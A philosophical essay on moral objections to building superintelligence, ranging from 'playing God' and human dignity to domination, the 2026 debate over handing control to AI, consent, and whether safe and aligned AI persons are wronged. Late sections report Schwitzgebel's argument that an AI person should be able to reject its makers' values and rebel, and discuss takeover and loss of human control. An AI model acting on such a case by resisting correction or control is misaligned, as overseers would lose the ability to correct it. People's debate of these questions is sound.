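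This seems to give the teacher what she wants, until one asks how a clever machine would threaten it. If people have dignity because they have souls, they keep it when a machine outthinks them, just as they kept it when a machine beat them at chess. If they have dignity because they are the cleverest beings around, they would lose it, but on that view a clever person already has more dignity than a slow one, which hardly anyone who talks about human dignity believes. So the accounts of dignity that people most want to defend are ones that superintelligence would leave alone. (She might mean instead that human beings should run their own affairs. That is an argument about freedom, and it needs no divine or natural limit.)

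### A permission that nobody would use

In *Fabricated Man*, the theologian Paul Ramsey (1970) considered cloning and other plans for the genetic control of human beings, and ended by accusing the modern intellect of a "penchant for species suicide". In his most quoted sentence, he wrote that people "ought not to play God before they learn to be men", and that "after they have learned to be men they will not play God".

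The first half of Ramsey's statement reads like a conditional ban, under which people may not play God until they have learned to be human. But he then predicts that nobody who has learned this will want to play God, so the ban is permanent in effect.

How much the maxim proves depends on how we read its prediction that people who have learned to be human will not play God. If it is an ordinary forecast, it could be wrong. Some wise and modest people might study superintelligence for thirty years and decide to build it, and the maxim would then give no reason to stop them. If wanting to play God is itself proof that someone has not learned to be human, the prediction can't be wrong, because anyone who builds superintelligence fails the condition by building it. On that reading, the maxim is a permanent ban even though it is worded as a temporary one, and anyone who defends it needs to give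 reasons for a permanent ban.

Some geneticists of Ramsey's day warned that harmful mutations were piling up and that humanity would decline unless people controlled their breeding. Ramsey replied that religious people have always affirmed that "God means to kill us all in the end", so saving the species cannot justify every means of saving it. The engineer would be unlikely to argue this way, because her whole case is that everybody might die. Ramsey's rule about means would hold even if everybody died because people followed it.

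People who say that we should not build superintelligence until humanity is wise enough are using the form of Ramsey's maxim without his theology. One can ask them what would show that humanity had become wise enough, and whether they would accept an attempt by people who met that standard. If they would treat any attempt as proof that the people making it were unwise, they are opposed to ever building superintelligence.

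### Repugnance and gifts

Kass's 1997 essay *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, an attack on human cloning, tries to defend a limit without naming its source. He asks whether anyone can give an argument that fully accounts for the horror of incest between father and daughter. The risk of birth defects doesn't explain it, since contraception would remove the risk but not the horror. We are surer that such incest is wrong than we are of any explanation, and nobody thinks we should be less sure until we have one. Kass concludes that in crucial cases repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it".

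Kass seems right that a moral conviction can be sounder than the arguments for it. But people have felt the same horror at interracial marriage, and were just as sure. He admits that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them, though not always for the better. So he needs a way to tell wise repugnance from unwise, and he turns to arguments to find one. Cloning, he says, would turn begetting a child into manufacturing one, and would give parents a kind of control over a child's nature that they should not have. These may be good arguments, but his case then rests on them, and his repugnance only helped him find them.

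Repugnance is also weaker evidence about superintelligence than about cloning. Psychologists have measured an aversion to playing God, but a warehouse full of computers doesn't disgust most people, and some find the prospect of superintelligence thrilling.

Sandel tries to explain the unease. He points out that we can call an athlete gifted without believing that anyone gave the gift, because we mean that the athlete didn't earn all of it. He thinks having children teaches people humility because they must live with what they did not choose. If parents could choose their children's traits, he expects they would lose that lesson and become answerable for traits that used to be luck. He also expects that successful people would find it easier to believe they owed nothing to the less fortunate, since talent would look like an achievement.

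Only some of this applies to machines. The hope of using a superintelligence to end disease, scarcity and death is a very pure case of the drive to mastery. But a superintelligence might well make people humbler, since nobody could take much pride in a talent for mathematics that a machine always surpassed. And if machines did all the work that now rewards talent, the talented would have less reason to think they deserved more than anyone else. Nobody knows whether people would come to value what they had not made or forget how to value it, and this is a question about the consequences of building a superintelligence.

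### Work that machines should not do

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued for a moral limit on the use of computers. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. Although his secretary had watched him work on it for months, she asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it. Some psychiatrists proposed using such programs on patients. Weizenbaum was appalled, and in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that there are tasks computers should not do, "independent of whether computers can be made to do them".

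Fifty years ago, Joseph Weizenbaum argued that however intelligent computers became, some acts of thought "ought to be attempted only by humans", so his objection did not depend on the machines failing. His examples included judging people in court and therapy. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had once asked him what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer, and answered "nothing". Weizenbaum thought this was the wrong question. Even a computer that knew everything a judge knows would not have lived a human life, and he believed that only someone who has should judge people.

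Weizenbaum described two groups of projects that he thought scientists should refuse. The first should disgust any civilised person, and included wiring an animal's brain to a computer and using machines where people need respect, understanding and love. The second had side effects that nobody could foresee or reverse, and he objected to these unless they met a pressing need that people could not meet in another way. This second objection is close to an objection about technical failure. Elsewhere in the same book, he wrote that since we have no way of making computers wise, we ought not *now* to give them tasks that demand wisdom. He doesn't always say whether he means that a project should never be done or only that it should not be done yet.

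Weizenbaum's argument has one large advantage over the teacher's, which is that it identifies who is wronged. Nozick's constraints protect somebody, and it was hard to say whom the maker of a harmless superintelligence had wronged. For Weizenbaum, it is the defendant whom a machine sentences, or the patient who confides in a machine that cannot understand her troubles. These people could be asked whether they are wronged, and some might disagree with him, since a defendant might prefer a fair machine to a bad-tempered judge.

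His limit applies to delegating tasks to a machine, so it does not rule out building a superintelligence. One that proved theorems and designed batteries, and never judged or comforted anyone, would not violate it. Someone could reply that people would soon give such a machine other work. That is probably true, but it is a prediction about how people would use the machine, not a moral objection to building it.

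### Catholic teaching on AI

The Catholic Church agrees with less of the teacher's letter than one might expect. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence that Pope Francis approved, describes science and technology as a way for people to work with God in "perfecting the visible creation". It mentions superintelligence but does not prohibit building it.

Many of the note's warnings concern harm, and an atheist could accept them. It warns that people's ability to control AI systems may diminish as the systems learn more independently, and that a few powerful companies hold too much of the technology. It also says that the risk to humanity's survival "demands serious attention", although it describes misuse by malicious people as the more pressing danger.

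The Vatican separately warns against idolatry. It fears that people who have lost touch with God will turn to AI for meaning, and that AI will be a more seductive idol than the old ones because it can speak, or seem to. The note argues that these people would ultimately be worshipping humanity and would become slaves to their own work. Proving the machine safe would not answer this objection, and might make the problem worse, since a machine that never failed anyone would be easier to worship. But idolatry is something people do with an object after it exists. Christians still wear gold wedding rings although Exodus condemns the golden calf, and a warning against worshipping AI likewise does not by itself rule out building it.

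On human standing, the Vatican rejects the third premise of the teacher's argument, that making such a machine would cross the limit. It holds that AI can perform tasks but cannot think, and that even a future machine that appeared intelligent would "remain functional in nature". It also holds that a person's worth comes from being made in the image of God and does not depend on skill, so an unborn or unconscious person has it in full. On this view, nobody can make a mind out of a computer, let alone one greater than ours, and the fault lies in pretending to have done so.

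Leo XIV, who became pope in 2025, has taken the same approach. He devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to AI. When he presented it in May 2026, he thanked a "Mr Olah", apparently Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic, and accepted an invitation "to walk together" (Leo XIV, *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV*, 2026). He would be unlikely to say this to someone whose work he considered sacrilegious. The previous November, he had told Catholic technologists that innovation "can be a form of participation in the divine act of creation", according to *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons*, a post in Letters from Leo, an American newsletter that supports him.

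Pope Leo XIV's gravest public warnings about AI have been about control. TGCOM24's *Papa Leone XIV* reported that in August 2026 he asked whether people would be able to control these machines in future. A month later, after President Trump had called such fears a hoax, Leo told reporters on his plane that they were not "fake news". He has called for slower development, but OK! Magazine's *Pope Leo Says AI Fears Aren't 'Fake News'* (2026) also reports that he is "relatively optimistic" that people can develop safeguards, so he is not asking for a permanent ban.

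In late October he spoke to a meeting that the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the call for a prohibition, helped organise. Letters from Leo reports that he told them "machines are tools, not persons", and that giving AI systems legal rights would leave people who suffer harm facing "a faceless entity". This is a claim about the machine's standing, and it comes with the practical reason that somebody has to answer for the damage.

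The Church's position is close to Weizenbaum's where it does say "never". Francis said that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being", and Leo has pressed governments to ban weapons that do. IBTimes UK's *Pope Leo's Warning About AI Weapons Reveals a Wider Divide* (2026) quotes his encyclical as saying that "no algorithm can make war morally acceptable". Both popes would object to these weapons even if they were more accurate. But this limit already applies to machines with little intelligence, and a superintelligence that killed nobody would not cross it.

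### Whether "playing God" means more than ignorance

People who accuse scientists of playing God are often worried about the consequences. A *Deccan Herald* column on AI illustrates the danger with a tale from the *Panchatantra*, the Indian collection of fables. Three scholars and a less learned friend find the bones of a lion. One scholar assembles the skeleton, another adds flesh and skin, and the last prepares to give it life. The friend asks them to wait while he climbs a tree. The lion then comes to life and eats the scholars. The story depends on the animal being dangerous, and would not work if the scholars had revived a goat.

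Barbara Reynolds, an ordained minister, writes that technology companies are playing God by creating machines in their own image. Her reason, unlike the teacher's, is that the machines will imitate their makers' flaws, which "spells trouble". She also compares AI to a match, which can warm a house or burn it down.

The philosopher C. A. J. Coady examined the phrase "playing God" in an essay for the collection *Human Enhancement* (2009). Believers describe God as all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good. On Coady's secular reading, people play God when they act with more confidence in their own knowledge, power and virtue than any human being is entitled to. This is a serious charge of overconfidence. If the phrase means nothing more, the objection becomes one about technical failure, and engineering evidence would answer it.

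The debate over genetic engineering gives some support to the view that this objection reduces to a concern about consequences. In 1980 the leaders of Protestant, Jewish and Catholic organisations in the United States warned President Carter that "those who would play God will be tempted as never before". A presidential commission then asked theologians what the religious objection was. It reported in *Splicing Life* (1982) that they mostly did not think the technique wrong in itself and were concerned about how people would use it.

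The success test doesn't so easily remove one part of Coady's account, confidence in one's own virtue. *Playing God*, a paper on technological hubris in literature and philosophy, attributes to critics such as the computer scientist Bill Joy the view that it is hubris to believe we "know enough or are responsible enough" for such technologies. If a superintelligence did what its makers intended, their knowledge would have been sufficient, but the outcome would still depend on whether they were good people, which alignment research would not change. This worry is still about what somebody will do with a machine, however, and better institutions could in principle address it.

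The philosopher of law Ronald Dworkin suggested in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000) that people recoil from playing God because their morality rests on a boundary between what we choose and what happens to us. Nobody is to blame when a child is born with a weak heart, for example, but if the parents could have prevented it, somebody might be, and the old rules don't settle who. On his account, people fear no longer knowing what is wrong more than they fear doing a particular wrong. Dworkin thought this explained the reaction but didn't justify it, and that refusing to go on would be cowardice.

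A superintelligence that worked would move that boundary further than genetics could. If it could cure anyone, every death would be somebody's decision. The fear is therefore a reason to wait even if superintelligence would work, but only until people have worked out who would be responsible for what.

The phrase can also be meant literally. Suppose a guest with excellent taste repaints his host's bedroom while the host is out. Even if the room looks better and the host likes it, he can still complain that it was not the guest's room to paint. This complaint does not depend on the guest's ignorance. Someone who believes that the making of minds belongs to God can object to superintelligence on the same grounds, and Coady's secular reading does not answer that objection. But the objection requires an owner, so a person who believes in no God, and doesn't think nature owns anything, has to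 fall back on the charge of overconfidence or mean something else by the phrase.

### Medicine and smallpox

If it is wrong to interfere with what God or nature has arranged, doctors do wrong every day. David Hume made this point in his essay on suicide, published after his death. Some people said that shortening one's life invaded God's province. Hume replied that lengthening it, or even turning aside a stone falling on one's head, would then invade it too.

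Some people did apply this argument to medicine. In 1722 Edmund Massey, a London clergyman, preached a sermon against the "dangerous and sinful practice" of inoculation, which meant deliberately giving people a mild case of smallpox to protect them from a severe one. He argued that disease was God's way of testing or punishing people. The two adjectives make separate objections, one technical and one moral. The procedure was dangerous, killing roughly one in fifty patients. Doctors answered that objection first with figures showing that natural smallpox killed far more, and decades later with a safer vaccine. No experiment ever showed that inoculation was not sinful, but people eventually stopped believing it was.

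Defenders of natural limits reply that their view still permits medicine. Sandel says that healing doesn't set out to master nature, because it aims at health, which is a limited goal. A surgeon who mends a broken leg is finished when the leg works, whereas the pursuit of ever better legs has no end point. Building a mind greater than any human one would not restore anything.

The distinction is real, but if going beyond restoration were enough to make an act wrong, telescopes and writing would be wrong too, since they extend human sight and memory rather than restore them. So would pocket calculators, which far surpass any human at arithmetic. The teacher could say that surpassing people at one task is harmless and surpassing them at everything is not. She would then need to explain what happens in between, when machines surpass us at half of what we do, or nine tenths.

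John Stuart Mill attacked the appeal to nature itself in an essay published in 1874. If "nature" means everything that happens, then people can't act against it, and a superintelligence would be natural too. If it means whatever happens without people, then every useful thing anyone does interferes with it. He also didn't think nature was a good example to follow, since most of the harms for which we hang people also occur in nature every day, on a huge scale. Frances Kamm replied similarly to Sandel, asking whether we should also honour cancer, tornadoes and poisons as part of what we have been given.

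Sandel doesn't have to say that we should accept everything we didn't choose. One can be grateful for some unchosen things and fight others, as most people do. But anyone who sorts them must be using a standard, such as whether a thing helps people to flourish, and that standard then decides which things to accept. If the standard is flourishing, curing cancer would count in a superintelligence's favor.

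### Hubris as a fault of character

Some defenders avoid most of these difficulties by no longer claiming that a rule was broken. Thomas Hill, in a 1983 paper on environmental ethics, describes a rich man who bought a house with a beautiful garden and a large avocado tree. The grass needed cutting and the man wanted more sun, so he cut everything down and covered the yard with asphalt. It was his property, and plants have no rights that he could have violated, but Hill still felt that something was badly wrong. He suggests asking what sort of person would do this instead of what was wrong with the act. The likely answer is someone who lacks humility, who can't see the worth of anything except its use to him.

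Kirkham suggests that objections of this sort express doubts about the agent, and Sandel's argument is perhaps strongest when read this way. Sandel says explicitly that he worries less about individual vice than about a habit of mind that a whole society might acquire. On this reading, a defender of the objection no longer needs to assume a divine owner or claim that everything natural is good, and can accept that a doctor who treats smallpox is plainly not showing hubris. The charge of hubris also passes the success test, because someone can show contempt for everything they did not make even if the project goes perfectly.

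It is much harder to justify a ban on the grounds of hubris, because laws forbid acts, and people can perform the same act for different reasons. If two laboratories built the same machine, one to be remembered forever and the other to cure dementia, the objection would apply only to the first. It would also lapse if the builders changed their approach, for example by spending fifty years on the problem, asking everyone's permission, and being ready to stop at any point. A critic could then accept that these builders are not hubristic, or repeat Ramsey's maxim and insist that anyone who wants to make such a machine must be.

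Character is also hard to judge from outside. The Deccan Herald column reports that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said one reason he builds AI is to draw closer to "what might be called God", the intelligence that may have designed everything around us. The teacher could take this as a confession of hubris, but people usually call it reverence when monks and astronomers say much the same about their own work.

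## Objections from freedom, consent and the status of the machine

A third reader of the newspaper might write, "I don't believe in sacred limits, and I accept that your machine will be kind. I still don't want to live under it." She thinks a superintelligence could violate her rights while doing exactly what its makers intended. Her objection doesn't rely on God, nature or the builders' character. Unlike the teacher, she can easily name someone the maker of a harmless superintelligence would wrong, namely herself.

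### A kind master

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) that people who survive only because a stronger agent wishes them well are already unfree. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that once computers got control we would survive at their sufferance, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Many people who took this seriously tried to make sure that the machines would be fond of us. Sparrow thinks that they missed the point, because we would still depend on the machines' goodwill.

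He takes his idea of freedom from Philip Pettit, who revived a tradition in political philosophy called republicanism (unrelated to the American party). For Pettit, freedom means that nobody dominates you, and one agent dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not it ever does. On the more familiar view, you are free if nobody stops you from doing what you want, so a slave whose master never interfered would be free. Republicans think this gets slavery badly wrong, because the master could change his mind at any time, so the slave has to keep him happy.

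Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces whoever interferes to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people see them. A tax collector interferes with citizens, but a court can stop him and voters can change the tax, so he doesn't dominate them. A dictator dominates people even if he interferes only for their own good, because they can't stop him when they disagree about what that is.

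Sparrow applies this to a superintelligence that could defeat any human attempt to limit its power. If such a machine is friendly, the only thing that keeps it from harming people is that it doesn't want to. He adds Pettit's test of whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. People living under a superintelligence would have good reason to pander to it, as dogs and cats work to please whoever feeds them.

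The objection passes the success test, since Sparrow assumes from the start that the machine is friendly. He is in effect claiming that the benefit *B* is negative, so the inequality that weighed *B* against the loss *L* fails for every value of *p*, including zero. In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) makes the point by noting that most people board planes even though a crash would kill them, because planes usually arrive. But if the best possible outcome were that hijackers let everybody go after a few traumatic days, you would stay at home whatever the odds of a crash.

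Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pet, but he says the benefits would have to be "spectacular indeed". So he either holds a side constraint against the loss of freedom that gives way above some threshold of benefit, or counts that loss as a very large harm to be weighed against the benefits.

### Limits, delegation and existing states

The obvious reply is to build limits into the machine, as a constitution limits a government. Sparrow accepts that people would remain free if the machine *could not* act against their interests. But he doubts that we could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and he worries that a machine with a fixed idea of our interests would serve the wrong ones. Both objections predict that the engineering will fail, so the success test excludes them. Sparrow also doubts that something incapable of wanting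 certain things is an agent. Luck answers that a person who is incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun is still an agent.

More of Sparrow's case therefore rests on failure than he acknowledges. The part that passes the success test applies to a machine that nobody can overrule. If the makers set out to build a machine that people could overrule and succeeded, it would not be anyone's master.

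Making a machine obedient moves its power to whoever gives the orders, and they might then dominate everyone else. If only a company's board can tell the machine to stop, everyone else depends on the board's goodwill. A republican would want the public to hold that power through courts, elections and similar institutions, which a laboratory can't supply by solving alignment.

One could object that existing states already fail Sparrow's standard. No single citizen could defeat an army, and most people live happily under governments that could crush them. Sparrow answers that citizens together can overthrow a government. They can do this because governments need them. Soldiers may refuse to fire, and workers may refuse to work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could weaken human control without a sudden takeover, by replacing human labour and thought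 until voting and consumer choice count for less. If this is right, the comparison with states supports Sparrow, because citizens would find it much harder to check a government that no longer needed them.

People also give up power voluntarily. A surgeon has complete power over a patient under anaesthetic, and nobody thinks the hospital has enslaved her, but she gives up control only temporarily and can sue afterwards. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty*, denied that freedom includes the freedom to sell yourself into slavery, since the sale destroys the freedom that was supposed to justify it. On the republican view, people can lend a machine authority as long as they can take it back, but they can't give it authority irrevocably, even if everybody alive votes to do so, because people born later would not have voted.

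Luck replies that if power we can't control is enough to make us unfree, a perfectly good God would dominate us too, so anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should hope that God doesn't exist. Some atheists do hope this, and Sparrow could agree with them. Luck thinks it makes more sense to give up the idea that we should want to be as free as possible.

He asks us to imagine people whom new technology has made so decadent that they plan to destroy or dominate every other civilisation in the galaxy, in order to protect their lives of luxury. In one future, their superintelligence can't act against their interests, and they carry out the plan. In another it can, and it stops them. The second future is better, although it is the one in which the machine dominates people. Luck concludes that we should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone stopping us when it is right to, which is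 roughly the freedom that good parents give their children. (He isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to have this power.)

Luck's example does seem to show that there are worse things than domination, but not that anyone may create something to dominate everyone else. You might be glad to learn that a wise and gentle alien civilisation was watching over the earth, and still object if your neighbours were building something similar in a data centre, because of what they were doing to you.

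### The dispute over handing over control

In late 2026, people in the AI industry began to argue publicly about whether they were working towards rule by a benevolent machine. The view that humanity should let aligned AI systems take charge became known as "handoverism", and most of the prominent people who commented on it opposed it.

Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser, attacked it in a lecture at Harvard on 22 October. In *The Silent Consensus*, an essay based on the lecture that OpenAI published as his personal view, he describes a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can. If human involvement only slows the company down, its managers have a strong incentive to hand control to the AI systems. When every company does the same, people lose control of the economy, though nobody decided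 that they should. Ball says that many in the industry quietly expect this to happen, and that he doesn't find it a positive vision.

Dean Ball's objection has little to do with the machines' competence. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a critical report of his lecture, he argued that people built civilisation and that this history justifies their staying in charge of it, an attitude he called "human chauvinism". This objection would still apply to a superintelligence that worked perfectly.

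Like Ball, Teslo (2026) reports this expectation. *Handing over humanity* quotes an employee of a large AI laboratory who expects an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule everyone. The employee said, "It's not my preferred outcome," but saw no other option once superintelligence exists, and feared extinction more. It is unclear how many people share this view. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, repeats Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. The estimate is one person's impression, published only three weeks after Teslo moved to San Francisco.

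Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", Common Dreams reported. He wanted technology that gives all humans more agency, and thought this would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with much of this but noticed that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or that a government should make it do so.

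Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, also denied holding the view that Ball described, though his earlier plans came close to it. In AXRP's *24* (2023), an interview from his time at OpenAI, he explained that his team wanted to train an AI system to do alignment research about as well as a person, then ask it to work out how to align superintelligence. This would delegate a technical problem and not government, but people who couldn't check the system's answer would be trusting it with everything that depended on that answer.

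The computer scientist Boaz Barak also wants people to keep control. He hopes to achieve this by using AI systems to monitor other AI systems and by keeping the aligned ones ahead of the rest. He thinks people will quickly lose control on the present course. His worry is mostly about technical failure, and better monitoring would address much of it.

The clearest appeal to rights came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who in late November rejected the charge that he wanted AI systems to govern. He said defenders of autocracy have claimed since ancient Greece that it makes better decisions than democracy. He argued that even if they were right, people should not give up legitimacy and self-determination for better decisions, and he thinks the same applies to rule by AI. Williams did not believe him, and thinks his earlier writing and the statements of other Anthropic leaders suggest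 otherwise. The argument does not depend on Amodei's sincerity, and it easily passes the success test because it holds even if the ruler would govern better than people do.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends a version of handover in *Against Against Handover*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He opposes "successionism", the view that AI systems should replace people or ignore their interests, and distinguishes handover from it. He regards the state as a service provider. He argues that we will let robots collect rubbish if they do it more safely than people, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently.

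Alexander starts with the army. Today a would-be tyrant needs soldiers who will obey him, and many would refuse. If AI systems replace the soldiers and take orders from the president, he can stage a coup whenever he likes, and if three officials must approve every order, they can stage one together. Alexander would rather have AI soldiers whose own values include loyalty to democracy. He admits that this is already a kind of handover, but says we have handed our governments to human soldiers in much the same way and the new arrangement would be "just more final".

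He then supposes that a perfectly aligned future version of Anthropic's chatbot Claude runs for president. It can't lie, its only aim is to serve, and its policies are closer to your views than any human candidate's. He asks whether you would vote for it, and expects people to resist by imagining that it must have some hidden flaw. He is applying the success test to voters, and he suspects that most objections to AI government are failure objections.

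He may well be right about most people. But if anything remains after the test, it is the belief that governing ourselves has value apart from how well we are governed. Suppose you had an uncle who would choose your career and your spouse better than you could. You might constantly ask for his advice and still not want him to choose. Anyone who doesn't feel this way about laws should probably vote for the machine, but anyone who does will think that Alexander's comparison of legislators to rubbish collectors leaves out the value of governing ourselves.

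Another of Alexander's proposals, a parliament of AI delegates, seems to offer a compromise. Each person trains a delegate to vote as they would if they were wiser and had more time, and can always override it. In theory, this meets the republican demand that people be able to take power back. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that people will spend their time after a handover telling AI systems about their values and commenting on proposals. One reader replied that people can judge difficult decisions only because they have made some themselves. If they stop making them, they will gradually lose the ability to judge, and may not notice. The machine's good performance would make this worse, because people would have no need to practise making decisions.

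*Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes a trust handoff from a decision handoff. Roughly, people have handed over trust once they depend on AI systems being aligned, for example because those systems run AI research and much of the military. They hand over decisions when they let the AI systems choose what to do. According to the post, companies and politicians could plausibly hand over trust while the systems could still be secretly misaligned, and people might then go on making the decisions for a long time.

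If everyone knew that the systems were aligned, nobody could object that trusting them was reckless. Most of the people who spoke against handover in 2026 objected to humans losing the power to make decisions, and they would have no objection left if humans also kept that power. Sparrow would still object, because by his standard, systems that could take over at any time already dominate us, even if they carry out every order.

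None of this is yet an argument against building superintelligence. Wang and Amodei both run projects to build very powerful AI, and they can consistently say that people should build it and then stay in charge of it. Opposing a handover is a reason to oppose superintelligence only if building it would lead to a handover. Ball thinks that competition pushes that way, and Teslo's laboratory employee thinks that there is no alternative. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* gives them some support, since it predicts that refusing to defer to AI systems will become less and less competitive, and that controlling sufficiently capable ones will become infeasible. Anybody who accepts this prediction and agrees with Wang that a handover is unacceptable should want superintelligence not to exist. Some participants in the dispute have drawn that conclusion, because every other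 plan they have seen either ends in a handover or looks worse. But the prediction is about economics and engineering, and it could be wrong.

### Risking everyone and deciding for everyone

Fithian wanted AI companies to stop training new models so that society could "deliberate broadly about how to proceed". People who say nobody asked them about superintelligence may be objecting to the danger or to being left out of the decision. The success test can distinguish these two objections.

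If a chemist stores explosives in the flat below yours, you can object that he is risking your life without your permission. If the explosives turn out to be bags of flour, and everyone knows it, you have nothing to object to. But if your neighbours meet while you are away and replace your home with a better one, you can still object that it was your home and they should have asked, even though the new one is better and they knew it would be.

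Philosophers who write about imposing risk have mostly discussed cases like the chemist's. Nozick saw that risk was a problem for his side constraints. If a rule against killing people also forbids a one-in-a-million chance of killing them, nobody may drive a car. Otherwise, a defender of the rule has to say at what probability it begins to apply, and any number looks arbitrary.

Sven Ove Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) suggests an answer that doesn't need a number. In his view, everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but this right can be overridden if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Other people's driving endangers you, but you may drive too, and lorries bring your food. A company that builds superintelligence at a 10% risk of killing everyone would have trouble meeting this standard. Its shareholders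 would take a large part of the gains, while a farmer who has never heard of the company would face the same risk and could not impose a comparable one in return. Luck's comparison with an aeroplane is misleading here because the passengers bought tickets for a flight they wanted to take.

John Oberdiek goes further in *Imposing Risk* (2017) and argues that imposing a risk on people can wrong them even if no harm results, because it takes away safe options they would otherwise have had. This would explain why the engineer could still complain about a gamble that had paid off. But nobody loses a safe option if everyone knows beforehand that the machine will work, so her objection is still a failure objection.

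The complaint about your home still holds, and so does the equivalent complaint about superintelligence, that a few hundred people would have decided how everyone else is going to live. It is no defence that everyone would have agreed if asked. A surgeon who operates on a conscious patient without asking has wronged her, even if she would have said yes, and could easily have avoided the wrong by asking.

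Asking eight billion people for their consent would be hard, and the objection might also rule out too much, since nobody voted on the printing press either. Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), argues that the principle that everyone whom a decision may affect should have a say in it would, taken seriously, give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. Anyone who uses the principle against superintelligence therefore has to explain why this decision is special. The best explanation is probably that nobody could opt out of it or reverse it. People could refuse to read printed books, and governments later regulated printers, but a superintelligence able to overrule people would leave them no way to avoid it or regulate it later.

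Requiring every person's consent would also let one stubborn objector deprive everyone else of a cure for cancer. Consent therefore has to mean something like a fair collective decision, which leaves the outvoted minority living with a machine they rejected. But they would have the same complaint about any law they voted against, and most people don't think this makes laws illegitimate.

Supporters of superintelligence can also object on grounds of consent. If a few governments ban it, they too decide for everyone, including a patient who will die of a disease that it might have cured. The usual answer is that waiting keeps the choice open for humanity while building closes it, but waiting doesn't keep the choice open for the patient. The answer also works only for a temporary ban. People who want to forbid superintelligence for ever, whatever later generations think, would be making an irrevocable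 choice for everyone, which is what they accuse the companies of doing. The objection from consent therefore fits a conditional ban, such as the one in the Future of Life Institute's statement, much better than a permanent one.

### When success is itself the wrong

The objections so far are made on behalf of people, but Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, raises one on behalf of the machine. In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)* (2025), he uses "person" for any being with moral standing similar to a human's, perhaps because it is conscious, can suffer and can reason about its own life. He calls a system safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match human goals.

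1. A safe and aligned system can't reject its designers' values or rebel against oppression.
2. Any AI system that is a person should be able to do both.
3. So no AI system that is a person should be safe and aligned.

Schwitzgebel's main example is Klara, the narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. She is an "Artificial Friend" whose makers designed her to care most about the child she serves. At the end of the book she stands in a junkyard, contentedly remembering her years of service. She has never suffered from her position or wanted any other. Schwitzgebel thinks building her was an atrocity, though a pleasant one, because her makers created a slave who couldn't even wish to be free.

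The second premise needs the most defence. Schwitzgebel grounds it in self-respect. We think it matters that people recognise the worth of every other person, so it would be odd if recognising their own worth didn't matter. He concedes that a classical utilitarian, who counts only pleasure and suffering, will probably disagree, since a world full of delighted servants contains a great deal of pleasure.

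Schwitzgebel doesn't object to service as such. His colleague Cam has cleaned the student cafeteria since the 1980s, enjoys the work, and spends his weekends riding a motorcycle through the desert. A robot could choose such a life without lacking self-respect. But it would be neither safe nor aligned in his sense, because it would quit if conditions got bad and wouldn't give up its motorcycle just because somebody else wanted it. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save a child may be admirable, but if he did it to save the child's left hand, he would be undervaluing his own life. A perfectly safe machine would always have to make the same mistake.

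This objection survives the success test. For an engineer, a machine that would never turn against its owners is the solution. Schwitzgebel thinks that if the machine is a person, its makers have wronged it by making it that way, and that the wrong gets worse the more fully they succeed.

However, Schwitzgebel's definition of alignment is narrower than one based on what the makers intend. Suppose they intended to create an equal that would keep its promises and sometimes refuse to help them. If the machine worked as intended, he would have no complaint. He objects to most makers' aim of creating a servant.

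Steve Petersen, another philosopher, thinks there is nothing wrong with a willing servant. As *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) recounts, he imagines a "Person-o-matic", a machine that makes artificial people to order, and argues that we may use it to make people who want above all to serve us. Unlike a slave-owner, who forces someone with other plans, we would force nobody, because no one with plans to override existed before we ordered the servant. And if we had ordered somebody with different desires, the willing servant would never have existed, so it is hard to see what the servant has to complain about.

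Schwitzgebel replies that giving a being a good life doesn't always excuse its creators. Suppose two parents have a child on the understanding that they will give it nine happy years and then painlessly kill it to save money. The child might prefer this to never having existed, but the parents still do something terrible. This shows that "it would not otherwise exist" is a poor defence, but it is less clear that it shows anything about Klara. The parents take away decades that the child would have wanted, while Klara gets everything she wants and would be baffled by anyone who tried to free her.

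A lot depends on whether we can wrong someone like Klara, who will never have any reason, by her own standards, to mind. Schwitzgebel thinks we can, and asks anyone who doubts it to consider the whole society, which would contain a race of masters and a race of people designed to serve them. Many people would find that revolting. But some of the revulsion may be about the masters and what such an arrangement would do to them, which would be an objection to the masters' character more than to the treatment of Klara.

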